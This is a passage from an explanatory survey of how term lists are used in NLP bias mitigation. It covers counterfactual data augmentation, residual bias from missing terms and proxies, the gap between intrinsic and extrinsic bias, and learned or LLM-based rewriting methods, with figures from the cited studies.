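Dorner and colleagues warn against relying on their labels in high-stakes systems. The raters often disagreed, nearly all the evidence came from people in the United States, and the raters were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people whom moderation decisions affect. The number of exceptions also depends on the voting rule. Dorner and colleagues mention requiring equal treatment whenever at least one rater asks for it, which would leave fewer exceptions than a majority vote. Exempting a pair whenever one rater objects to equal treatment would leave more.

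## How do mistakes in the list become residual bias?

Residual bias is the difference that remains after mitigation in how a model treats groups. A faulty term list can leave bias behind in several ways. The examples in this table assume counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

| Route | Example | What stays in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A missing term | The list has no entry for "hers" | Sentences with "hers" gain no matching copies with "his" |
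| A wrong counterpart | "Her manager called" becomes "Him manager called" | "His manager" gains no new examples |
| A word wrongly included | "Manager" becomes "manageress" | "Manager" keeps its association with "he" |
| A context exempted by rule | The program skips words that refer to Elizabeth | Text about named people keeps its original balance |
| A proxy | Women's biographies mention yoga more often | A model can guess the gender without any listed word |

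A proxy is a word that is not a protected term but reveals the group through the company it keeps.

### How much bias a missing word leaves

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much bias missing words leave behind. Suppose that a corpus has 100 gendered references near "nurse", 90 female and 10 male, and that the list covers 80% of each. In the swapped copy, 72 female references become male and 8 male references become female, while the other 18 female and 2 male references stay as they are. The copy therefore has 26 female references. Adding the 90 in the original gives 116 female references out of 200, or 58%.

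Another way to get this figure is to note that the references the list catches end up evenly split, while those it misses remain 90% female:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58.$$

If $p$ is the original female share and $c$ is the coverage, the female share after CDA is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - c)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With 80% coverage, CDA removes 80% of the excess over one half, which falls from 40 percentage points to 8.

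Coverage may differ between the genders. If it is $c_F$ for female references and $c_M$ for male ones, the female share after CDA is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p\,c_F - (1-p)\,c_M\right].$$

If the list covers 70% of female references and 90% of male ones, 63% of the references near "nurse" remain female. Reversing the two coverage figures lowers that share to 53%. For a word that appears mostly near female references, the list's coverage of female references matters most.

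An uneven list can also create bias. If a word starts with equal numbers of male and female references, covering 90% of the male references and 70% of the female ones leaves it 55% female, because the copies turn more male references into female ones than the reverse. A rule that exempts some contexts has the same effect as low coverage. In the earlier executives example, the rule for named people left the program covering 11% of the references to men and 50% of those to women. The formula gives 87.5% male for those figures, which matches the earlier result.

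The calculation assumes that every swap is correct and that the missing words are as skewed as the listed ones. It also leaves out proxies and counts words without accounting for how a model learns from them. A model might apply what it learns about "she" to "heroine", in which case the calculation overestimates the residual bias.

Whatever the coverage figures, CDA splits the references that the list catches exactly evenly between female and male. A test that uses the same list could therefore find no bias, even if 63% of all the references near "nurse" are still female.

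### Terms kept off the list

A better test leaves some protected terms off the list during training and checks whether the effect carries over to them. Garg and colleagues did this with their toxicity classifier. They randomly chose 35 of their 47 single-word terms for training and held out the other 12. The table shows the average difference in score between harmless comments and their swapped versions.

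| Method | Trained terms | Held-out terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mitigation | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness (one placeholder for all trained terms) | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| CDA | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on score differences, strongest setting | 0.002 | 0.076 |
| Weaker penalty, on non-toxic comments only | 0.012 | 0.095 |

The strongest penalty removed almost 99% of the difference for trained terms but only 16% for held-out ones. When the penalty was applied only to non-toxic comments, the difference for held-out terms grew slightly.

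The coverage calculation has a limit, because more balanced training data does not guarantee equal scores. In the CDA row, the list covered every trained term, yet most of the difference remained. On artificial template sentences, the difference grew from 0.180 to 0.226.

A missing term can also make things worse for the groups that are on the list. "Jewish" was a trained term and "Christian" was held out. The original classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" a score of 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. Under blindness, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference nearly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.45. "Jewish" now shared a placeholder with "gay" and the other trained terms, and the classifier had learned to treat that placeholder as a sign of toxicity, while "Christian" was still an ordinary word. The strongest penalty gave the two sentences nearly equal scores, 0.13 and 0.14, but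 the average for held-out terms shows that this result was unusually good.

Later work gives a mixed picture. *BiasEdit* (2025) reduces stereotypes by editing a trained language model. One of its tests replaced key words in the test sentences with synonyms that the editing had not used. As in the stereotype tests described earlier, the ideal score is 50. For race, all four models moved closer to 50. For gender, GPT2-medium stayed at 52.53, Gemma-2B hardly changed, Llama 3 improved from 45.37 to 49.19, and Mistral went from 48.20 to 58.17, which is much worse. (Mistral has the same score, 58.17, for religion, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

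*Open-DeBias* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It trains small add-on modules on 300 examples from each of five categories of bias, including age and gender, then tests them on 26 other categories. Models with the modules did better than ordinary versions of the same models across a broad range of the new categories. On bias about cleanliness, for example, one model scored 0.77 with the module and 0.12 without it. The modules may have learned a general behavior, such as not guessing when a question gives too little information, which could carry over to new groups more easily than one tied to particular words.

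### Measuring bias with the swap used for training

Lu and colleagues tested a small language model with openings such as "He is a" and "The man is a". For each occupation, they averaged the difference in its log-probability between these openings and their female versions. They then averaged the absolute values of these results over all occupations.

The original model scored 0.054, which means a typical occupation was about 5.5% more probable after one gender than after the other. Swapping every listed word cut the score by 85%, to 0.008. The version with the proper-noun veto cut it by only 46%, to 0.029.

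The words the veto leaves unswapped could explain much of the difference. If bias fell in proportion to coverage, these words would have to make up almost half the words the simple swap changes. That's plausible, because the training text came from Wikipedia.

However, the test favours the simple swap. Lu and colleagues used that swap to make the female versions of the test openings, and they note that training on it should remove all the bias they measure. The openings contain no names and no "her", so the test doesn't measure the benefit of the veto in avoiding errors such as "King Elizabeth" or "him manager". The training set was also small, with about 7,600 sentences that contained a gendered word, so chance may have affected the results.

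A test with other sentences and words would be fairer. In the word-vector tests by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, the veto left clearly more bias only in news text, so the figures of 85% and 46% are a poor measure of how much extra bias the veto leaves.

Combining methods can overcorrect and reverse the direction of bias. In one of Lu and colleagues' coreference systems, CDA cut the bias score from 2.95 to 0.93. When they also applied the 2016 method of debiasing word vectors after training, the score rose to 2.03, and every occupation leaned female. A score that measures only the size of the bias would not show this reversal.

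### Gender among the neutral words

The best-known evidence that mitigation can hide bias comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined word vectors from the 2016 method and the GN-GloVe vectors of 2018. Both methods measure a word's gender by its position along a direction from "she" to "he", and both make neutral words score close to zero on that measure.

Gonen and Goldberg observed that this hardly changes how similar the neutral words are to one another. Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors of two neutral words and $b$ the gender direction, with length 1. After the 2016 method removes the gender component from each, their similarity is

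$$u' \cdot v' = u \cdot v - (u \cdot b)(v \cdot b).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6 and each has a gender component of 0.3. Removing that component lowers their similarity only to 0.51. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg devised the two tests for remaining bias that Hall Maudslay and colleagues later adapted. In one, a program sorts the most biased neutral words into two groups using only their vectors. In the other, a classifier predicts whether each word originally leaned male or female. Guessing would be right half the time.

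| Vectors | Sorting matches gender | Classifier is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| After the 2016 method | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary GloVe | 100% | 98.7% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg then ran the three association tests described earlier, on careers, mathematics and science. Two of the tests normally use gendered words such as "girl" and "brother". They used first names instead, because both methods handle the gendered words on the list well and testing with those words would have made the methods look better. All three associations were statistically significant in both sets of vectors.

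These results are for the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the average neutral word may retain less bias. Gonen and Goldberg also did not test an application. Their example is a résumé-sorting program that could learn from stereotyped words to prefer men, even if it is never given anyone's gender. Their evidence shows that the vectors contain enough information for this to happen.

Adding more gendered words to the 2016 method would not solve the problem, because the remaining bias is in the relations between neutral words. Changing the training text is more promising, and the names intervention described earlier reduced this kind of clustering.

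### Proxies

Even perfect coverage leaves a problem for classifiers. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of nurses' and surgeons' biographies, and 90% of the nurses but only 10% of the surgeons are women. If the word "yoga" appears in 30% of women's biographies and 5% of men's, it appears in 27.5% of the nurses' biographies and 7.5% of the surgeons'.

Suppose we add a copy of every biography with all the gendered words swapped. Each copy keeps the word "yoga" and the correct occupation, so the two percentages do not change. The classifier can still use "yoga" to predict "nurse", even though the word no longer predicts "she". A female surgeon who mentions yoga is therefore more likely than her male colleagues to be misclassified as a nurse.

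Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, looked for proxies by counting which words appear together. For a word $x$ and a protected term $y$, their score is

$$\frac{\log \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that both appear in the same sentence or document. The score is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never do. In online biographies, "software" and "technology" went with men and "yoga" with women. "Husband" was a sign that the biography was about a woman, because it usually appeared in "her husband".

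Their method replaces both the protected terms and the highest-scoring proxies with a blank before BERT learns the task. In a toxicity test built from templates, they measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences, averaged over 50 groups. The rate was 7.3% without mitigation and 7.7% with only the protected terms blanked out. Blanking out both the protected terms and the proxies reduced it to 1.8%.

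The classifier originally flagged every harmless sentence containing "gay". With proxies removed, it flagged far fewer, though the paper gives the figure as 38% in the text and about 18% in a caption. The proxies for "gay" included slurs and insults, which explains why removing the word alone did so little. On real comments the improvement was smaller, from 3.6% to 1.7%.

Proxies mattered less for predicting occupations from biographies. When Panda and colleagues blanked out the pronouns, the typical difference in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation fell from 14.5 percentage points to 10.3. It fell to 8.8 when they also removed proxies. Blanking out 30% of all words at random left a difference of 11.0 points, so part of the improvement may have little to do with gender. Removing proxies also lowered overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.4%, because a word such as "software"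 helps predict someone's job.

Panda and colleagues suspect that proxies are a particular problem for models already trained on a large amount of text. Such a model learns to predict missing words from their neighbours, so it links protected terms to the words around them before it is trained on the task. They cite Steed and colleagues, who found that removing protected terms from the task data reduced bias only in models without this earlier training.

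Their method can also produce a list with mistakes, because someone must set the score above which a word counts as a proxy. It also finds only words that appear alongside a protected term, so it could miss a word that people use in place of the term.

### Whether a fix to the general model reaches the task

Researchers distinguish intrinsic bias, found in a general model or its word vectors, from extrinsic bias, found when the model does a particular task. Many methods use a term list to reduce intrinsic bias, and researchers hope this will also reduce extrinsic bias.

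Training on a task can partly undo the debiasing of word vectors. Lu and colleagues debiased the vectors of two coreference systems before training. Bias fell by 32% in the system that kept its vectors fixed, but by only 15% in the one that adjusted them during training. They conclude that the second system had relearned the bias from its training text.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two kinds of bias in hundreds of models. They found no relationship that held across tasks and languages, so a lower intrinsic score did not reliably mean a fairer application.

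Word choice may explain part of this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) argues that the two scores in that comparison usually measured different biases. There is little reason to expect a test about women and the arts to agree with one about women and engineering. The paper proposes taking the words for the intrinsic test from the task itself, such as the occupations and gendered words in a coreference test.

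*Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) found a similar lack of agreement in newer models that represent words in context. The correlations between intrinsic scores and bias in three tasks were weak and inconsistent. For one task, training the models on it weakened every correlation, though it might have been expected to strengthen them. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) argues that intrinsic bias is only theoretically harmful until someone shows an effect on a task.

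*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested three intrinsic methods on two versions of BERT. The first was CDA during general training. The second, Context-debias, retrains the model so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words. The third, Sent-debias, removes a gender direction from the model's output, much like the 2016 method.

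By one common measure of intrinsic bias, Context-debias had greatly reduced bias and Sent-debias had made it worse, but another common measure gave the opposite result. Tokpo and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise gender from the vectors of gendered words and applied it to stereotyped words such as "engineer". For one model treated with Sent-debias, the classifier guessed the expected gender almost as accurately as before treatment, though with less confidence.

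None of the three methods alone consistently made the final classifiers fairer. Tokpo and colleagues suspect that the word list limited Context-debias, because debiasing words makes little difference if they seldom appear in the biographies or comments being classified. Sent-debias made the classifiers less sensitive to swaps of gendered words, but it did not significantly narrow the accuracy gap between men and women.

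Swapping or removing gendered words in the task's own training data helped more. The accuracy difference was smallest when Tokpo and colleagues used CDA both in general training and on the task data. They also found that the ready-made version of the biographies with gendered words removed was based on a very short word list, which they extended with more gendered words and first names.

These results come from older models and mostly from classification, so they may not carry over to current chatbots. Still, they suggest testing a list on the task people will use the model for. Parihar and colleagues did this in 2026, measuring bias in biographies, sentence similarity and inference as well as in the general model.

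### A proof that covers only the chosen words

Testing can't rule out every failure, so Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, set out to prove that replacing gendered words cannot change a classifier's answer. Their classifier reads a sentence that gives a person's sex, occupation, working hours, relationship and other details from a 1994 US census record, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

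They first train word vectors on the 2016 gender words, so that gendered words lie very close together and unrelated words lie far apart. They measure the distance between two vectors by the largest difference in any coordinate:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert_\infty = \max_k |u_k - v_k|.$$

For each sentence, they look for the largest distance $\epsilon_{\max}$ by which all the word vectors can move without changing the answer. If $\delta$ is the largest distance between a gendered word and any of its permitted replacements, the sentence gets a certificate when

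$$\delta \le \epsilon_{\max}.$$

The method certified 45 of 50 sentences for a model with eight layers, a fairness score of 90%. An equally accurate model with ten layers scored 12%. The larger model may still be fair, because the method can fail to find a proof even when a model is fair.

The guarantee depends on which replacements count. Chen and colleagues used the 50 words nearest to "male" and the 50 nearest to "female" in the vectors they had just trained. These include "woman", "brother" and "queen", but also "deer", "busch", "gonzales" and "lion". Bolukbasi and colleagues had also kept "lion" on their list in 2016. Extra words do little harm here, because they only make the proof cover some pointless replacements.

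Missing words are a bigger problem. "Wizard" and "witch" should have moved close together, but after training they were still 0.0538 apart. The threshold $\delta$ was 0.0003, and no sentence had an $\epsilon_{\max}$ above 0.00095, so exchanging these two words is far outside the guarantee. This does not worsen the score, because neither word is among the nearest neighbours of "male" or "female". The test can therefore leave out a gendered word that training failed to bring close.

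"Husband" and "wife" matter much more than "wizard" for predicting salaries. A married man's record may contain both "male" and "husband", so changing his gender means changing both words. "Husband" and "wife" were 0.0006 apart, twice the threshold. If every sentence had to meet that distance, 39 of the 50 would pass and the score would fall from 90% to 78%.

The published table of distances also seems to contain an error. The largest difference in any coordinate cannot exceed the straight-line distance, which combines the differences in all coordinates. But the table lists a largest difference of 0.0820 between "wizard" and "witch" before training, and a straight-line distance of only 0.0333. Every other gendered pair has the same problem, so the two "before" headings are probably swapped. If so, training moved "wizard" and "witch" further apart on the measure the certificate uses, from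 0.0333 to 0.0538. The "after" columns are consistent, so the figures above still hold.

The guarantee also doesn't cover proxies for gender. A certified classifier makes the same prediction when "female" is replaced with "male", but it may still predict lower pay for occupations or working hours that are more common among women.

Chen and colleagues also used the method to prove that a toxicity classifier would still flag a comment if someone replaced one offensive word with another. They certified half of the test sentences. One of the words they present as toxic is "gay", and training had placed its vector close to those of swear words. A certificate can therefore guarantee that the classifier treats "gay" like a swear word, which is the kind of bias that Garg and colleagues were trying to remove.

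## Can a model replace the list?

An incomplete list leaves bias behind, and people can't easily notice which words they have forgotten. Researchers have therefore tried to automate some of the work with a model. They have four main ways to do this, and all four still require people to make choices.

| Approach | What the model does | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the list | Finds gendered words and their counterparts | A first pair of words and the text to search |
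| Learn to rewrite | Rewrites a text for another gender | The word list or human rewrites it learns from |
| Prompt a large language model | Rephrases a swapped text, or does the swap itself | The word list or the instructions in the prompt |
| Drop the list | Learns to rely less on single words | The words that test for bias |

### A list grown from "she" and "he"

In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) start with one pair of words, "she" and "he". They collect the context-dependent vectors that BERT produces for each word across a set of Wikipedia articles, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. They then apply the classifier to the other words in the articles, and add a word to the list if the classifier confidently assigns it to one gender in at least one sentence.

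A second model finds the counterparts. It converts each vector $z$ into a new one, and its training pushes the information about gender into the first few numbers. Write the result as $T(z) = (g, r)$, where $g$ is the gender part and $r$ is everything else. For "actress", $r$ should hold roughly the idea of a person who acts. The program replaces $g$ with $\bar{g}$, the average gender part of words for the other gender, and converts back:

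$$z' = T^{-1}(\bar{g}, r).$$

It repeats this for many occurrences of the word and keeps the counterpart that comes up most often.

The resulting list has sensible pairs such as "aunt" and "uncle" or "heiress" and "heir", and it includes "himself" and "herself", which the 2018 dictionary lacks. It also has entries that a person would probably have removed. "Widow" becomes "man", which loses the meaning that a spouse has died, and "human" becomes "female", so "human rights" could become "female rights" (a constructed example). Some names have no stable counterpart. "Thomas" becomes "Elizabeth", "Elizabeth" becomes "John" and "John" becomes "Jane".

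People still choose the first pair, the articles and the level of confidence a word needs. Tokpo and Calders also add name pairs using the method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The program can't learn any word that BERT splits into several pieces, which probably excludes many rare words.

FairFlow then uses the list to swap the words in a text and tries to repair the result. A model called ELECTRA flags words that look out of place, and another called BART replaces them. Finally, BART trains on the original texts and their repaired copies until it can produce a swapped text directly.

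Tokpo and Calders also ran the last two steps with the older hand-made dictionary, to separate the effect of the learned list from that of the repairs. They trained classifiers on deliberately unbalanced biographies and online comments. The table shows the difference between texts about men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified the target category, such as toxic comments. The last column uses another classifier to estimate how completely the swap changed the gender of the comments.

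| Training data | Gap, biographies (points) | Gap, comments (points) | Gender changed, comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original text | 13.3 | 12.0 | 16.0% |
| Hand-made list, direct swap | 5.5 | 1.0 | 79.0% |
| Hand-made list, repairs and trained model | 4.4 | 0.5 | 78.0% |
| Learned list, repairs and trained model | 5.7 | 4.0 | 70.7% |

On biographies, the learned list did about as well as direct swapping with the hand-made list. On comments, it changed fewer texts and left a larger gap. The test set had only about 1,000 comments, so a 4-point gap comes to roughly ten comments. The hand-made list with repairs left the smallest gap in both columns, which suggests that the repairs help more than learning the list does.

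The repairs could reintroduce stereotypes, because ELECTRA scores words by how well they fit the context. For example, the swap might correctly turn "She is a nurse" into "He is a nurse". If ELECTRA scores "nurse" as unlikely after "he", BART could replace it with "doctor", and the copy would then reinforce the stereotype that the swap was meant to weaken. Comparing the occupations before and after the repairs would show how often this happens.

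### Models that learn to rewrite

Tokpo and Calders had used the same repairs in their 2023 generator, which starts from the hand-made dictionary with names. A classifier then discards any repaired copy whose gender has not changed. BART learns from the remaining pairs, while a second classifier penalises outputs that keep the original gender.

The generator can make swaps that the dictionary it learned from misses. The dictionary turned "prides himself on his hands-on approach" into "prides himself on her hands-on approach", while the generator correctly changed "himself" to "herself". It also changed "Mark" to "Helen" where the dictionary method had left the name alone.

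The repairs were essential. When BART was trained on the dictionary's raw output without them, the estimated share of biographies that changed gender fell from 99.0% to 66.4%. The raw output scored 98.7%, so training on the dictionary's mistakes produced a model much worse than the dictionary. With the repairs, BART left a gap of 4.3 points on biographies, against 4.5 for the dictionary with names. On comments the dictionary did better, leaving a gap of 2.1 points against BART's 3.9.

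The generator also made changes that had nothing to do with gender. It turned a Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing, and "I couldn't read an article" into "I didn't even read an article". A book called "Eat This Again" became "Eat That Again". A table of word pairs would have left all of these unchanged except the degree.

Human rewrites are a better source of examples, but they cost more. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes PANDA, a collection of about 98,600 passages and their rewritten versions, produced by 524 crowd workers. A worker received a passage, a word that refers to someone in it and a target such as "man", "non-binary" or an age group. The worker rewrote the passage so that this person matched the target and everyone else stayed the same. Qian and colleagues trained BART to do the same task from the same three inputs,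 and they call the resulting model the perturber.

One of their examples shows the perturber's advantage over rules. The original sentence is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". One rule-based tool changed nothing, and another produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek before sliding in next to him". The perturber produced "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her". It correctly changed the first "her" to "his" and kept the second, which refers to the friend.

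The perturber's output was on average 5.2 word edits away from the human version, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two tools. This comparison somewhat favours the perturber, which had trained on rewrites by the same group of workers and could have learned their style of rewriting.

A word list still determines what gets rewritten. Qian and colleagues used 785 terms and a name-recognition program to find passages worth showing to the workers. When they applied the perturber to a large corpus, they again used a word list to select the word to change. The perturber could correctly handle a pronoun that no rule covers, but it would never receive a passage whose only gendered word was missing from the list.

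The perturber also learned from the workers' doubtful decisions. In a passage about the Battle of Bannockburn, someone had marked "Scots" as a racial term. With "African American" as the target, the human version and the perturber's version both had "the Blacks" advancing on the English king. Four experts checked 300 passages and estimated that 5.7% of the data contained factual changes that could offend a marginalised group.

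Training a language model on the rewritten corpus had mixed results. On the sentence-pair test described earlier, where 50 is ideal, the gender score improved from 54.6 to 51.1 and the race score from 54.8 to 54.3. The age score got much worse, going from 49.4 to 60.9, which raised the average over all categories from 54.3 to 56.2.

### Adding a large language model to the swap

Parihar and colleagues keep the list and use a large language model to improve the text around it. Their method, Context-CDA, has four steps:

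1. Flip the gendered words with the 2018 GN-GloVe list.
2. Ask Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, to rephrase each sentence with more context.
3. Measure how uncertain the smaller model that will train on the sentences is about each one's meaning, and discard the most uncertain 30%.
4. Train the smaller model on the rest.

For the third step, a program samples several rephrasings and groups those that mean the same thing. If the probability is spread over many groups, the meaning is uncertain.

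The table gives the results for two of the five models. The bias scores come from the tests StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one.

| Model and method | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, no mitigation | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
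| BERT, ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, no mitigation | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, ordinary CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA's main advantage is in language: it lowered BERT's language score by only 1.2 points, compared with 11.5 for ordinary CDA. The two methods' bias scores differ by at most 1.5 points, and for GPT-2 ordinary CDA came closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs. On tasks such as recognising occupations, Context-CDA mostly did about as well as ordinary CDA.

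Some of the gain in language ability may have little to do with gender. The rephrased sentences are longer and more varied, and any fluent text of that kind might have preserved the model's abilities. To test this, a researcher could have Llama 3 rephrase the original sentences without flipping gender and train a third model on the result.

The filter could also remove the wrong sentences. A small model with strong stereotypes may be most uncertain about sentences that contradict them, and these are the sentences most needed to correct those stereotypes. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard valuable complex examples, but they found that a threshold of 30% worked best.

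A large language model can also do the whole swap from a written instruction. This requires no word list, but someone still has to write the decisions the list contained into the instruction. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) prints such a prompt, used on online posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The prompt sets a target gender for the writer and for the other person in the quarrel, and keeps everyone else's gender the same, with one exception. If the writer has a partner who is not part of the quarrel, the partner's gender changes only when the writer's does.

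The rule about partners keeps a husband and wife from becoming two husbands when only the writer's gender changes. A researcher could reasonably want to keep the partner the same person in both versions instead. No word list could express either choice, because the list contains "husband" and "wife" but not whose husband or wife is meant.

### Training without a list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, use no word list in training. Like Garg and colleagues, they try to stop a classifier from flagging a harmless text because of one word, such as "girl" in a tweet.

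Models such as BERT build up the representation of each word from the other words in the sentence. Attention weights set how much each word contributes. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$, with the weights for each word adding up to 1, the entropy of word $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}.$$

The entropy is low when a few words get most of the weight and highest when the weight is spread evenly. The method averages the entropy over the words in each layer $\ell$ of the model to get $H^{\ell}$, and training then minimises

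$$J - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell},$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to every word equally, so nobody has to say which ones name a group.

Attanasio and colleagues compared this with a 2020 method by Kennedy and colleagues that reduces the importance of 24 listed terms. They used both methods to train misogyny detectors, then tested the detectors on template sentences containing words for women. Half of the sentences were hateful. The score is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one with the same word, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

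| Method | English | Italian |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mitigation | 70.97 | 47.30 |
| Term list (machine-translated for Italian) | 78.11 | 45.54 |
| Term list without "woman" and "women" | 68.58 | – |
| Attention penalty, no list | 80.08 | 48.59 |

The third row is some of the clearest evidence that a gap in a list can do harm. Removing two of the 24 terms took the list-based method from well above the unmitigated detector to slightly below it. Those two terms were the ones that also appeared in the test, so this was the most damaging gap possible. With the full list, the list-based method did slightly better than the attention penalty on two related measures.

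The Italian template scores are little help in judging mitigation, because every method scored below 50 and none of the detectors could tell hateful templates from harmless ones. On the ordinary Italian test set, the attention penalty raised the score for detecting hateful text from 83.6 to 84.7. The English improvement is more informative, and the template score rose similarly on a second English collection, from 69.4 to 74.3.

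People still chose the words in the test templates, 12 for English and 18 for Italian, so even a method that trains without a list needs one for evaluation. The trained model can also be used to find terms for a list, since it relies most on the words with the lowest entropy. For English these included "girls", but also "shut", "stupid" and "trying". Attanasio and colleagues advise against building a new model on such a list alone.

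The attention penalty never compares a text with its swapped version, but *Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such swaps. It tested how much flipping the gendered words in template sentences changed a classifier's rate of positive decisions, using BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on tweets and on Wikipedia comments. The attention penalty made the treatment of the two genders less equal in three of the four cases, by between 0.2% and 3.3%. Ordinary CDA made it more equal in all four, by between 0.8% and 2.0%. Several of these changes are smaller than the variation between training runs, but nothing in the results suggests that the penalty can replace a list.

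Zayed and colleagues propose that spreading attention helps only if the stereotyped words are among those the model already concentrates on. If they are elsewhere in the sentence, spreading attention exposes the model to more of them. In their experiments, BERT became fairer with wider attention, while RoBERTa did best on both the tweets and the Wikipedia comments with narrower attention.

Zayed and colleagues' own method therefore adjusts attention in either direction after training. It multiplies the scores behind the attention weights by a number $\beta$, where values below 1 spread attention and values above 1 concentrate it. They choose the value that makes the classifier treat original and gender-flipped sentences most alike, so the method still needs a list of gendered words, but only to choose $\beta$. The same value of $\beta$ also reduced other kinds of bias.

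Another drawback of the attention penalty is that users can't choose which groups to protect, as Greco, Zhou and colleagues point out in *NLPGuard* (2024). Their program first finds the words that most influence a classifier's decisions. ChatGPT then sorts these words into nine categories from British equality law, such as age, sex and religion, or marks them as belonging to none. Finally, the program removes or replaces the protected words in the training data.

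In a toxicity classifier, 23% of the most influential words were protected terms, and the method cut the classifier's reliance on them by 60% while accuracy rose slightly. A list made this way includes only words that the classifier relies on. The list's quality depends on the texts used to find those words, and legislators chose the categories. Removing the words also leaves proxies in the text, which is the weakness of blindness described at the start.

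### Fixed rules or a rewriting model?

The simplest argument for rules is speed. In the training method of Demir and colleagues, each pair of prompts produces 32 answers at a time, and every answer needs a swapped version. A word table can make these swaps almost instantly, but a language model would have to write 32 more texts. Speed can also matter when choosing between two rewriting models. Qian and colleagues found that an alternative to BART was slightly better on some measures but 16 times slower, so they used BART.

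Rules are also easier to reproduce and check, because the same table gives the same output every time and a reader can look up why a word changed. Draelos argues that a language model can alter any word in a text, whereas fixed rules can't change a word without gender. The claim about fixed rules is true only if every word on the list is gendered wherever it appears, and "Count" in the earlier example is not.

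Unwanted changes are most dangerous when they themselves involve a social group. If a rewriting model swaps "he" for "she" and also makes the advice gentler, a researcher may mistake its bias for that of the model being tested. This is one reason Demir and colleagues used rules instead.

FairFlow gives examples of such changes. Llama 3 turned the titles "Miss Ukraine-Earth" and "Miss Earth" into "Mister Ukraine-Hero" and "Mister Hero". When asked to change a religion, it wrote that a man "converted from Islam to Islam". ChatGPT did better on both texts but sometimes left names unchanged, especially those of public figures. These were 2024 models, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

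Simple rules can also work well. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped only the pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The models' accuracy then differed less between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against one. The gap shrank for both model sizes tested, and for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions.

The case against rules is that a table of word swaps can't take context into account. In the beauty contest text, the same woman is "Christina" in one sentence and "Kristina" in another. The dictionary method replaced the names with "Joe" and "Gilbert", as if they belonged to two people, while ChatGPT used "Christian" both times. The dictionary method also produced "most beautiful boys of the world", where ChatGPT wrote "most handsome guys".

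Implied gender is even harder. While editing the novels, Draelos found that even "cheekbones" could suggest a man in a scene about shaving. Demir and colleagues accept that a language model could handle names, coreference and complex rewrites that their rules miss.

Measurements that would show whether a model can replace the list are hard to find. The closest figure from 2025 comes from Görge and colleagues, whose rater judged 77% of decisions about gender correct when a large language model chose most of the replacements. Kotek and colleagues found few errors when models rewrote texts containing "he" or "she", but those models only had to keep a person's gender, which is easier than changing it. A better test would run a current model and fixed rules on the same texts and have people count the missed words and unwanted changes.

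For now, some researchers use a language model for part of the work and rules for the rest. Demir and colleagues had one model, Kimi K2.5, write their prompt pairs and a second model review them. Each pair was written only once, so this was practical and left time to check the result. They used rules for the answers, which the model under training produced in far greater numbers.

Draelos's pronoun method combines the two within a single sentence. Draelos still edited about 38 sentences (1.1%) of *The Great Gatsby* by hand. Some edits corrected missed words, and others dealt with details such as the cheekbones.
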